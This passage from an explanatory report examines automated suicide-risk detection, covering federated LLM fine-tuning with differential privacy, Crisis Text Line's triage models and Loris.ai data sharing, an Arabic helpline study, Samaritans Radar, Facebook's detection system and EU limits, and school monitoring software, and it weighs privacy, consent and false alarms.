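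FedMentor tested five small LLMs with between 350 million and 1.7 billion weights. Sending a whole model back and forth is slow, so the study used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a 2,000 × 2,000 table of weights, a full table of changes would hold 4 million numbers. LoRA instead learns a 2,000 × 16 table and a 16 × 2,000 table and multiplies them together, which takes only 64,000 numbers. The three clients together exchanged between 50 and 173 megabytes a round. Shrinking the update does not make it private, and *LoRA-Leak* (2025) deals specifically with membership tests on models fine-tuned with LoRA.

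In each round, every client trained the adapter on its own posts, added the noise and sent the result to the server, which averaged the three results. If the quality of the replies fell below a threshold, the server cut the noise by a fifth. The whole experiment ran on one machine with at most two graphics processors.

### What FedMentor's results show

One program checked the replies for toxic language, and those that passed are counted as "safe". Another scored their relevance by comparing meanings. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two largest models.

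| Training | Relevance: Dreaddit | Relevance: IRF | Relevance: MultiWD | Safe: Dreaddit | Safe: IRF | Safe: MultiWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 93 | 79 | 80 |
| Federated, no noise | 62.4 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 93 | 78 | 80 |
| FedMentor | 62.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 92 | 79 | 81 |
| All posts pooled, no noise | 91.3 | 92.2 | 88.1 | 90 | 65.5 | 67 |

The first three rows are almost the same. Federated training seems to have left the model's replies about where they were, so the noise had nothing to damage. Pooled training did change the replies, making them much more relevant but also making many more of them toxic on two of the datasets. Sarwar and Roy Dipta conclude from the second and third rows that strong privacy does little harm, but a fair test of how noise affects the model would need a federated model that had clearly learned something.

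The paper's abstract also reports that FedMentor raised the share of safe replies by up to three points over federated training without noise. In the main results for the fine-tuned models, the largest rise is two points, and the largest fall is four (from 96% to 92%, for the smallest model on IRF). A toxicity filter is a weak test of safety, since a reply can be polite and still wrong for somebody who is suicidal.

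The follow-up experiments raise more doubts. With Qwen3-0.6B, all three reported scores are identical to one decimal place at IRF budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, although the noise should have changed tenfold. With the smallest model, two runs that the paper lists with the same three budgets had average safe rates of 97% and 75%, a gap far larger than the effects under study. Giving every client the same budget of 1.0 produced the highest share of safe replies, 99.7%, which does not support the paper's case for a separate budget per dataset.

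The privacy guarantee itself is doubtful. To know how much noise is enough, one has to know how far one person's data could move the update, and FedMentor's algorithm has no clipping step to limit this. The standard formula for this kind of noise is

σ ≥ Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

where Δ is the furthest that one record can move the whole update. With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, noise of 0.024 is enough only if Δ is below about 0.0025, across an adapter with millions of weights. Nothing in the algorithm ensures that.

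Each extra round also reveals more about the data, so a budget of 0.5 per round could add up to 4 over the eight rounds of the follow-up experiments. Sarwar and Roy Dipta acknowledge that they did not add up the privacy loss over the rounds or test the model with attacks. They describe the protection as covering each user, but each client holds thousands of people's posts and the paper never defines one person's share of them. The budgets in the table are best read as noise settings rather than proven values of ε.

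### Whose text these systems have learned from

FedTherapist was one of three other projects aimed at phones or other small devices. Shin and colleagues used ten days of speech recorded near the phone and text typed on it, from 46 of the 52 people they recruited online. They measured depression with a standard questionnaire, and participants rated their own stress, anxiety and mood. A model trained by federated learning on speech and typing detected depression with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for a model that used data such as location and sleep. As in DP-CARE, it worked best to leave BERT unchanged and train only a small classifier (0.72 in an early comparison, against 0.52 when they adapted BERT as well). With 46 people, these figures are very uncertain.

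Shin and colleagues collected all participants' text centrally to run these experiments and deleted it afterwards under their ethics rules, so participants did not get the privacy that the finished system would offer. This is hard to avoid in early research, because researchers cannot compare designs on text that never leaves the phones.

*FedMentalCare* (Sarwar, 2025) trained classifiers on the same stress posts as DP-CARE. BERT's F1 was 80.4% with three simulated clients, compared with 81.9% when the posts were pooled. The two models small enough for phones had F1 scores of 67% and 68%, but their accuracy was about 51%. Labelling every post as stressful would give almost the same scores, so these models had probably learned nothing useful. Sarwar ran the experiments on a rented Google computer and left differential privacy for later work.

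Ahmed, Muntakim and colleagues (2024), in *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts*, trained on five actual smartphones and report results comparable to pooled training. They had planned to use text from the phones' owners, but they needed more text and could not easily verify its labels, so they loaded public Reddit posts onto the phones instead.

| Study | What the text was about | Who held the text in the experiment |
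|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Suicidal ideation | 201 simulated users |
| Sawhney and colleagues | Suicidal intent and suicide risk | The researchers, no federated learning |
| Basu and colleagues | Depression, sexual harassment | The researchers, or 10 simulated clients |
| Shin and colleagues | Depression, stress, anxiety, mood | The researchers |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Depression | Five real phones with public posts |
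| Sarwar | Stress | One or three simulated clients |
| Karpontinis and Soufleri | Stress | The researchers, no federated learning |
| Sarwar and Roy Dipta | Stress, wellbeing, feeling like a burden | Three simulated clients |

Only the first two studies used data about suicide, and neither combined federated learning with differential privacy. None of these studies was run across real hospitals or helplines.

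Federated learning would let real hospitals share what a model learns from labels, but clinicians at each site would still have to read and label that site's notes. In the 2022 CLPsych task, four psychologists reading the same posts agreed only weakly. Clinicians at separate hospitals would be reading different notes, and nobody could check whether they meant the same thing by "severe" unless some of the text left its site or outside annotators could log in to read it, as in an enclave.

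## Crisis Text Line: ranking messages by risk and sharing them with a company

Helplines hold some of the best material for training a classifier, because people write to them during a crisis and a trained listener assesses each person. No real helpline took part in the federated experiments, but Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers free counselling by text message, was training classifiers on its own conversations by 2017. It also gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a customer-service company it had founded. It ended that arrangement in January 2022, three days after a news report about it.

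### How the queue works

The service opened in 2013 and has since handled more than 12 million conversations in the United States, according to Crisis Text Line (2026). Its founder, Nancy Lublin, described the process in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020):

1. The person texts in and describes the problem in a few opening messages.
2. A classifier reads those messages and ranks the person in the queue by severity.
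3. A volunteer counsellor with about 30 hours of training takes up the conversation.
4. A paid supervisor with a master's degree in a relevant field watches it.

The classifier only ranks the messages, and the counsellor assesses the risk. The helpline considers a risk imminent if the person wants to die, has a specific plan and the means to carry it out, and intends to act within 24 hours. If the person cannot or will not plan for their own safety, the counsellor contacts the emergency services.

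The first version of the queue searched for about 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide", which staff had chosen mostly by instinct. It flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal. It also missed people who used none of the words, as in the invented message "I've written the letters and tonight is the night". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes its replacement, which learned which words and phrases mattered using pointwise mutual information:

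score = log₂(share at high risk among conversations with the phrase ÷ share at high risk among all conversations)

If 5% of all conversations are high-risk but 40% of those containing "say goodbye" are, the phrase scores log₂ 8, or 3.

On more than 45,000 new conversations, this model was 90.2% accurate. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. Most of the gain was in false alarms, since a 13% cut would lower a miss rate of 30%, for example, only to about 26%. The accuracy figure means little by itself, because a model that flagged nobody would have been about as accurate if fewer than one texter in ten was at imminent risk.

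The helpline then moved to an ensemble of neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the ensemble identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and enabled the helpline to answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. According to Caring Magazine, an earlier version helped during a surge after a US election, when messages rose fourfold and high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average.

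The 86% is recall, and the helpline does not report a false-alarm rate. If "high-risk texters" means the people the model flagged, the waiting times also leave out the people it missed.

### Why false alarms matter less in a queue

A false alarm does less harm here than in the earlier screening examples, because everyone in the queue has asked for help and will get a counsellor anyway. Suppose 100 people are waiting and 5 are at imminent risk. A model finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 10 others, so only 29% of its alarms are right. If counsellors answered in order of arrival, a person at risk would have about 50 people ahead of them on average. Answering flagged people first would reduce that to 6 or 7 for the four the model found.

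The fifth person is worse off than before, because all 14 flagged people go ahead of them. On average, they now have about 57 people in front.

danah boyd, a technology scholar who spells her name in lower case, was a founding member of the helpline's board. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she writes that she struggled with triage for years because opening messages are an unreliable guide and the signals can be biased. She would have preferred to answer everyone at once. She accepted triage for the times when there were too few counsellors, because minutes matter during an attempt.

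Stanford HAI reports fuller figures for another service's triage model, CMD-1, which has 97% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate and helped cut response times from over ten hours to ten minutes. Its developers argue that the clinical team should choose the alarm threshold. *When AI Listens First* models a helpline where callers talk to an AI system before some of them reach a counsellor. It finds that a more accurate system may not improve results once waiting and hanging up are taken into account.

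### What makes a helpline's labels good

After each conversation, the counsellor fills in a survey that records what it was about, and the model learns from these answers. The Maryland clinicians had to judge people from a post or two, but a counsellor can ask whether the person has a plan. Labelling adds almost no work because the assessment is already part of the counsellor's job.

The labels have weaknesses too. The neural networks were trained on every conversation that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", which is probably a broader group than the people at imminent risk. In the original system, flagged conversations appeared in orange, so counsellors could see the software's assessment. If that influenced how they labelled a conversation, the model would have been trained partly on its own predictions. The helpline also often doesn't learn what happened next because, as boyd notes, emergency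 responders don't necessarily report back.

The review *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026) describes classifiers for crisis chats and hotlines as the most developed work in the field. It also notes that many studies are retrospective and that this work does not show the models are ready for real-time decisions.

### The Loris.ai affair

Between February 2016 and July 2017, Crisis Text Line let academics apply to study de-identified conversations in a data enclave. Its website promised that there would be no commercial use, "Never ever ever." Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer, reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that this wording was gone from the site by 29 July 2017. Public records show that Loris.ai was created on 16 November 2017 and received a licence to use the de-identified conversations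 on 10 January 2018. Lublin ran both organisations.

The board wanted to raise money and use the helpline's methods more widely. The charity's income in 2017 was $2.6 million, according to Mashable. According to boyd, the board had refused to sell data outright and had decided against billing insurers, who mostly wanted the data. But companies might pay for training in handling difficult conversations, and the charity would own part of the business. The helpline defended the idea in a post quoted by Truth or Fiction: "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?"

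Loris ended up selling software that helps customer-service agents gauge a customer's mood and reply. In 2021 it was still advertising that its AI drew on nearly 200 million Crisis Text Line messages.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. According to Silicon Republic's summary of the story, Loris had promised the helpline a share of its revenue, and the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half.

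Crisis Text Line first defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*. The statement explains that software removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, and that Loris was the only for-profit company to receive such data. It also quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, which had called the helpline "a model steward of personal data".

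EPIC (2022) objected to the quotation, which came from a 2018 letter supporting the helpline's request for emergency location data. At the time of the letter, EPIC had discussed only data sharing with academics, had done no technical review and did not know about Loris. In 2022 it wrote that using these conversations commercially crossed an ethical line, however well the helpline had removed identifying details.

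On Monday 31 January, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote to the helpline asking it to stop sharing data with Loris. That evening it announced that it had stopped, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* adds that it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. boyd wrote that she had been wrong to agree to the relationship with Loris. Shout, a British helpline that uses the same software, told the BBC that Loris had never received its data.

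On 22 March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how the helpline obtained consent. Reierson's commentary, published more than two years later, mentions the request but no result.

In *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025), Dena Trujillo, the helpline's later chief executive, writes that the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and never made money from the relationship. She adds that an ethics board has overseen its in-house research since 2023, as was already true of research by outsiders. She also says that the privacy policy now opens with a plain summary and that people can have their conversations deleted by texting one word.

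Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) could still allow a similar arrangement. It lets the helpline share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason" and keep the data indefinitely. It also states that the helpline cannot take back anonymised data it has already shared, so a later deletion request may come too late.

### Was it consent?

The helpline automatically answers a person's first message with its terms of service and privacy policy, and treats the person as having agreed to them. In the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, accepted that this might be legal consent but doubted that it was "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". boyd had never believed that texters would read the terms. The WIRED essay *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether people would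 have kept texting if the reply had said plainly that their conversation would help a subsidiary build customer-service tools.

The main argument for sharing the conversations is that they were anonymous. Gunther Eysenbach, a journal editor, points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025) that ethics boards routinely waive consent for research on de-identified data. But many companies have no such board. Anonymity also protects people only from being identified, and does so imperfectly, as the hospital notes showed. People may still object to their conversations being used this way, even if nobody can identify them.

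Reierson adds that the transcripts also contain the volunteers' words, and that some texters are children. The academics who advised on the earlier pilot accept that the terms could have been simpler. They maintain in *Authors' Reply* (2025) that research supervised by an ethics board was sound, and say that nobody on their advisory board knew about Loris.

boyd's defence of the helpline's own uses is stronger than her defence of Loris. She argues that refusing to learn from past conversations would be unethical, because the next person in crisis would get worse help. Asking permission first would also damage a triage model in particular. The helpline could add a request to the optional survey that it sends people afterwards, but those in the worst danger are probably the least likely to fill it in, and the model most needs their conversations.

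A customer-service product does not have the same need, because it could have been built from the conversations of people who agreed to share them once they were calmer, or from actual customer complaints.

The remaining argument for Loris is that its profits would have paid for counsellors. That is a reasonable aim for a charity in a badly funded field, but the texters had no say in the arrangement, and it brought the helpline no money. By 2020 the helpline's income had reached $49 million, from donors and corporate supporters.

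### A Lebanese helpline that kept its recordings

Embrace, which runs Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline, shared its calls with researchers in a more limited way. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts without receiving any recordings. A voice can identify a caller and can't be edited out of a recording as a name can, so speech-recognition software adapted to Levantine Arabic transcribed the calls on the helpline's premises. A second model there removed the names of people, places and organisations before the researchers received the text. The researchers had ethical approval and no contact with the callers.

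The helpline's operators ask callers the C-SSRS questions and record the answers. Ma and colleagues grouped the five levels of ideation into two yes-or-no tasks, and a call could be positive for both. A call was "at-risk" if the caller reported either of the two lower levels, a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide. It was "high-risk" if the caller reported having thought about a method, intending to act or having a plan.

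Although the helpline's work produced labels, most calls were unusable. Of 987 transcripts, 545 matched a record in the helpline's database, and 438 of those had clear records with at least one ideation question answered. After the team removed calls with ambiguous labels or incomplete translations, 383 remained. All had lasted between five and ten minutes, so the study did not test longer calls.

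The team fine-tuned LLMs on the Arabic transcripts and on another LLM's English translations of the same calls. The table compares the main model for each language on calls held out of training.

| Task | Text and model | Cases found | False alarms | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Arabic, AceGPT-70B | 12 of 18 | 3 of 42 | 0.81 |
| High-risk | English, Llama-3.3-70B | 16 of 18 | 6 of 42 | 0.85 |
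| At-risk | Arabic, AceGPT-70B | 29 of 39 | 10 of 36 | 0.73 |
| At-risk | English, Llama-3.3-70B | 30 of 39 | 9 of 36 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference. With instructions alone, AceGPT, which specialises in Arabic, found none of the 18 high-risk calls and Llama found 11.

The table changes both the model and the language, so the effect of translation can't be isolated from it. The team also trained five models on both versions, and nine of the ten comparisons favoured English, some only slightly. The models' original training data probably contained far more English than Arabic. The comparison leaves out 29 calls whose translations were incomplete, and a helpline that translated first would have no reliable result for calls like those. The test had 18 high-risk calls, so the difference between 12 and 16 could also be chance.

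The best models did worse on at-risk calls, with a macro F1 of 0.79 in both languages. Ma and colleagues suggest that talk of a plan is direct, whereas milder ideation sounds much like the general distress most callers express. This is plausible, but in Arabic the gap between the two tasks amounts to one or two calls. All five LLMs trained on the Arabic transcripts, and three of the five trained on the translations, also missed a larger share of the high-risk calls than of the at-risk ones.

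The models read whole calls, which probably include the operator's questions and the caller's answers, so to some extent they were recognising the answers that had produced the labels. Crisis Text Line's classifier has a harder task because it reads only a few messages, sent before anyone has asked anything. A model like the Lebanese one could not rank a queue because it reads the whole call. Ma and colleagues propose other uses for it, such as picking out calls for a supervisor to review or reminding an operator to complete the assessment.

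## Samaritans Radar and Facebook: scanning posts for signs of suicide

Samaritans, a helpline charity in the UK and Ireland, and later Facebook used software to look for suicidal thoughts in people's posts. Unlike people who text a crisis line, these people had not asked for help, and they often did not know their posts were being scanned. Samaritans suspended its system after nine days. Facebook's has run since 2017 in much of the world, but only in a limited form in the European Union.

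### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar on 29 October 2014 as a free add-on for Twitter. Samaritans (2014) presented it as a way to give friends a second chance to see worrying tweets they might have missed. Anyone could sign up on a website in two steps. The app then checked the tweets of everyone the subscriber followed against a list of words and phrases, which included "help me" and "hate myself", according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears*. When a tweet matched, the app emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on reaching out, but did not notify the person who had written it.

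Subscribers agreed only for themselves, but the app scanned every account they followed. The charity said it was scanning more than a million accounts, according to eTeknix's *Samaritans Charity Pulls its Controversial Twitter App*. If a typical subscriber followed 300 accounts that no other subscriber followed, about 3,300 sign-ups would be enough to cover a million accounts.

The launch announcement cited a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. This population-level association does not show that a list of phrases can identify individuals in danger. For example, a list containing "help me" would also match someone asking for help moving furniture.

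Critics' most practical objection was that harassers could sign up too. A bully who follows 500 people would normally have to read many tweets to notice that one of them was at a low point, but Radar would have emailed the bully that tweet. People who used Twitter to talk about their mental health said they would start to censor themselves. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* reports that the app felt to many of them like surveillance and an invitation for strangers to interrupt with uninformed advice. More than 1,200 people signed a petition asking Twitter to suspend the app.

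Samaritans replied that the tweets were public and that anyone could opt out by sending it a direct message, ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported. But the app did not contact the people it monitored, so they could opt out only if they had heard of it some other way.

Some critics thought the app broke data protection law, which places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. On 4 November the charity said it had taken legal advice and believed that it was neither a controller nor a processor. It argued that even if it were a controller, an exemption for protecting people's "vital interests" would probably apply. The claim that it was not a controller looks weak, since Samaritans had commissioned the app and decided what it would do. The exemption is a reasonable argument for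 a tweet that announces a suicide, but hard to justify for every tweet containing "hate myself".

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November and apologised a week later, accepting that it should have consulted more widely. It closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and says it deleted all the data.

### How Facebook's system works

Facebook's system sends its alerts to the company's reviewers, so a bully doesn't see them. Users had long been able to report worrying posts, but many went unreported or were reported too late. Facebook introduced automated detection in 2017, after several people had broadcast their suicides on its live video service. Scientific American's *Can Facebook's Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* describes one of these cases, in which a friend saw a 14-year-old girl's video and alerted the police, but help did not reach her in time.

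Facebook (2018) described the system in some detail, though the company has since added a note that the information may be out of date. The engineers began with a list of phrases and gave it up for the same reason as Crisis Text Line, because people use the same words in other contexts. They then trained classifiers on posts that users had reported, with the reviewers' decisions as labels. A new post went through these steps:

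1. One classifier scored the text of the post and another scored the comments under it. Each split the text into chunks of varying length and added up learned weights, which were positive for chunks more common in suicidal posts and negative for chunks more common in the others.
2. Neural networks scored the post and the comments again. A separate network scored each comment individually.
3. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, combined these scores with other facts, such as the time of day, the day of the week and the number of reactions.
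4. If the final score was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer.
5. The reviewer decided whether the person might be at risk. If so, Facebook showed the person support options the next time they opened the site. In the most serious cases, a second review could lead to a call to the emergency services.

Comments help the classifier because friends know things about the person that are not in the post. They tended to write "Tell me where you are" under posts by people in imminent danger and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. The system recorded the highest comment score as well as the average, so one worried reply among fifty cheerful ones could still count. The classifier has less evidence when a person's friends do not reply, and isolated people may be among those who most need help.

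Facebook did not publish the threshold in step 4. Lowering it would find more people at risk, but because suicidal posts are so rare, most of the extra posts sent to reviewers would be harmless, and checking them would delay the response to urgent ones.

### Better negative examples, fewer false alarms

Facebook's early classifier flagged so many harmless posts that it was of little use to reviewers. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains that the team fixed this by changing the negative examples, which teach a classifier what not to flag. These had first come from the whole range of Facebook posts that were not suicidal. The team replaced them with a much smaller set of posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless. Many were jokes and exaggerations like the company's example, "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Machine-learning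 engineers use the term hard negatives for negative examples that closely resemble positive ones.

Invented numbers show why this works. The table gives the share of posts of each kind that contain a phrase.

| Phrase | Confirmed suicidal posts | Ordinary posts | Reported posts judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| "want to die" | 40% | 0.02% | 30% |
| "homework" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

Against ordinary posts, "want to die" is 2,000 times as common in the suicidal ones, and "homework" tells the classifier nothing. A post with both phrases therefore looks 2,000 times as typical of suicidal posts as of ordinary ones, and the classifier flags it. Against the reported posts judged harmless, "want to die" is only 1.3 times as common in the suicidal ones and "homework" is a twentieth as common. Multiplying the two gives 0.07, so the same post now looks about 15 times as typical of the harmless group.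 (Multiplying treats the phrases as independent, which is a simplification.)

By the same arithmetic, a suicidal student who mentions homework would also score low, so the change may reduce recall as well as false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a post also teaches the classifier to ignore others like it. Card says the new examples made the classifier more precise but gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases, before or after.

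The labels also depend on who reports posts. People whose friends never report them are missing from both groups of examples, unless the system later finds them. Each label records whether a moderator judged that the post expressed suicidal thoughts under the company's rules, not a clinician's assessment or what later happened to the person.

### Wellness checks

In November 2017, Facebook said that automated detection had contributed in one month to more than 100 wellness checks, which are visits by police or other emergency workers to see whether someone is safe (Comstock, *Facebook shares updates on use of AI for suicide prevention*). By September 2018 the total was over 1,000. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, reported in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day. That number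 seems to include posts that users reported, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that automated detection found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. This figure compares the software with users' reports. It is not recall, because it leaves out everyone whom neither found. A product manager quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) said the AI was more accurate than users' reports, but gave no figures.

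None of these accounts gives the classifier's precision or recall, or the share of flagged posts that reviewers dismiss. They also omit how many visits found a person in danger, how many ended with the person in hospital or under arrest, and what happened to the people afterwards. Meta says that wellness checks have saved lives, and some very likely have.

If one in ten referrals in 2025 concerned somebody in immediate danger, emergency workers would have visited 1,900 people who urgently needed them and 17,100 who did not. Whether that is a good result depends mostly on what happened in the other 17,100 visits.

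Many of those visits may have done no harm, and some may have been welcome, but a police visit can frighten a person in distress, reveal their state of mind to family or neighbours, or lead to a hospital stay they did not want. In the United States, police have shot people during wellness checks. Where attempting suicide is still a crime, a referral could expose the person to prosecution. People who learn that a post can bring the police may stop posting about how they feel, as Radar's critics warned. But an ambulance or a police car may be the only help that can reach someone within minutes, and friends who read the post may not know where the person is.

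### Why the system stops at the EU's border

Facebook left the EU out when it extended the system beyond the United States in late 2017. In early 2019 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to introduce the system there. Facebook planned to monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram and pass details of people at risk to police and voluntary organisations. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the regulator questioned the legal basis for this and the safeguards for health data, which the GDPR specially protects. Facebook relied on an exemption for processing in the public interest, but that exemption must have a basis in EU or national law. The regulator suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities across Europe, and the pandemic slowed those consultations.

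In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the tool only to enforce its content rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns. From November 2020, software in the EU could therefore stop recommending a post that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, and could delete the post if it rated a violation as very likely. It could not pass the post to a reviewer who might offer the writer help, so reviewers could offer help only if another user had reported the post.

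According to the Financial Gazette, Tara Hopkins, Instagram's public policy director in Europe, explained that a reviewer would sometimes have to decide whether to send a person extra support, and that regulators might treat that decision as a "mental health assessment". EU law usually favours human involvement, since Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but in this case involving a reviewer made the legal problem worse.

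The restriction protected people in the EU from an unwanted police visit based on a scan, but it also meant that someone's post about wanting to die could disappear from view without anybody asking how they were. Daniel Reidenberg, who runs an American suicide prevention charity, warns in a testimonial on Meta's website that if people share their pain and a platform removes it, "we've missed a chance to save someone's life". Meta allows people to discuss their own suicidal thoughts, so removals should mostly affect posts that show or encourage self-harm.

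In The Journal's *DPC paused Facebook's plan to expand its suicide and self-harm prevention tools* (2021), Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, said that the project "needed further thinking and analysis" and that Facebook had accepted this. In Britain, which had left the EU, the company began sending detected posts to reviewers in April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. The reviewers could direct people to charities such as Samaritans or call the emergency services. Instagram said at the time that it did this everywhere except in the EU.

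The full system still seems to be unavailable in the EU in 2026. On its *Suicide prevention* page, Meta says only that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries", and it does not appear to have announced an agreement with its EU regulator. The wider legal argument was still going on in April 2026, when Meta objected at a meeting to regulators' interpretation of Article 22, saying it would undermine online safety (EDPS, 2026). The EU data protection supervisor's published note of the meeting does not mention suicide detection.

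The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on the confidentiality of communications, also covers private messages. Facebook (2020) said that this law prohibited messaging services from using data to detect child abuse material and other kinds of harm.

### Medicine or rescue?

Much of the ethical dispute is about whether scanning posts is more like medical screening or more like a passer-by calling an ambulance.

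A health service that wanted to screen a whole population would have to show that screening did more good than harm, and an ethics board would review the trial. Facebook's system, which The New York Times called "most likely the world's largest suicide threat screening and alert program", also judges people's state of mind, and can lead to an intervention they never agreed to. Meta says its algorithms are not meant to diagnose or treat any condition, but the effect on a person visited by police is the same whether or not the company calls the judgement a diagnosis. On this view, the company should have asked for consent, or at least had the system reviewed by outsiders who could reject it.

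One argument for acting is that most people would expect a friend who read a goodbye note to call for help without first getting consent or an ethics board's approval. Facebook already called the emergency services about posts that users reported, and automated detection can find similar posts that no one reports. If it works, more people could die for every month that a trial delays it. An opt-in system would also miss many of the people it was meant for. Dan Muriello, an engineer on the project, told Card that the team were not doctors and were only "trying to get information to the right people quickly".

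The comparison with a friend is weakest on scale. A friend comes across one post, but Facebook searches for such posts among more than a billion people, so it makes far more mistakes and needs to know how many. It is also far better placed than a friend to find out. It could ask emergency services what they found, survey people some months after a visit, and publish the results without shutting the system down. The duty to rescue is a good reason to respond to an alarming post, but it does not explain why Facebook has published so little about what happens after it responds.

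In the journal article *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, Facebook's team (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018) discusses the competing values it weighed when designing the tool. Most companies are less open than this, but the team that weighed the values was also building the product.

People also disagree about what the system should prevent. *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a philosophy handbook, stresses that people consider suicide for very different reasons and that these differences matter ethically. A classifier's score cannot distinguish a terminally ill person's settled wish from a teenager's crisis, though a reviewer might. Most defenders of intervention would answer that there is a strong reason to check on someone even when their wishes are unclear, because a crisis often passes and a death cannot be undone.

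As a partial compromise, the company could ask users, while they are well, whom to contact if it becomes worried about them. Some would name a sister or a doctor, and some would prefer that nobody call the police unless a life is in immediate danger.

Since July 2026, Meta has instead alerted parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. For now, a person reviews each flagged conversation first. The alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026 (The Irish Times, *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots about suicide*, 2026). Meta already alerted these parents to repeated searches about suicide on Instagram, and it extended the search alerts to Facebook in October (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly'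 search for self-harm content*, 2026). It is also building a way to call the emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with the chatbot.

Like Radar, these alerts use software to watch one person and notify another. They avoid two of Radar's faults, because a stranger cannot sign up to receive them and a human checks the chatbot alerts. Meta says it will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. That makes sense if a false alarm leads only to an awkward talk at home. It is much harder to defend when a teenager is in distress because of a parent.

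## School monitoring software: false alarms and exposed student writing

Meta alerts only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, but in American schools the district usually decides whether to monitor every pupil. Software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Bark scans what pupils write on school laptops and in school accounts, and alerts staff to signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. Most districts seem to use such a program, according to Jessica Welburn Paige, a social scientist interviewed in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024). *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that Gaggle covers roughly 6 million students in 1,500 districts.

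### How a flag reaches the school

Gaggle's process has five steps:

1. The software scans what a pupil searches for or writes on a school device at any hour, and on a personal device whenever the pupil is logged in to a school account.
2. An algorithm picks out possible signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers.
3. If a reviewer thinks the matter may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school.
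4. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the pupil.
5. School staff decide whether to talk to the pupil, call the parents or involve the police.

Monitoring can also pick up text that a pupil never sends. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes a high-school student in Marana, Arizona, who typed a joke threat about a bad grade into a draft email at home, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her within the hour.

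*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock and ten used AI to flag activity, but only six described a human review team. Two said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police. The study relied on what the companies advertise and did not test how well their products work.

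According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), GoGuardian began with keyword matching, which produced thousands of needless alerts, and added machine learning in 2018. GoGuardian's suicide-prevention product, Beacon, grades alerts by urgency. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours.

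### How many alerts are false

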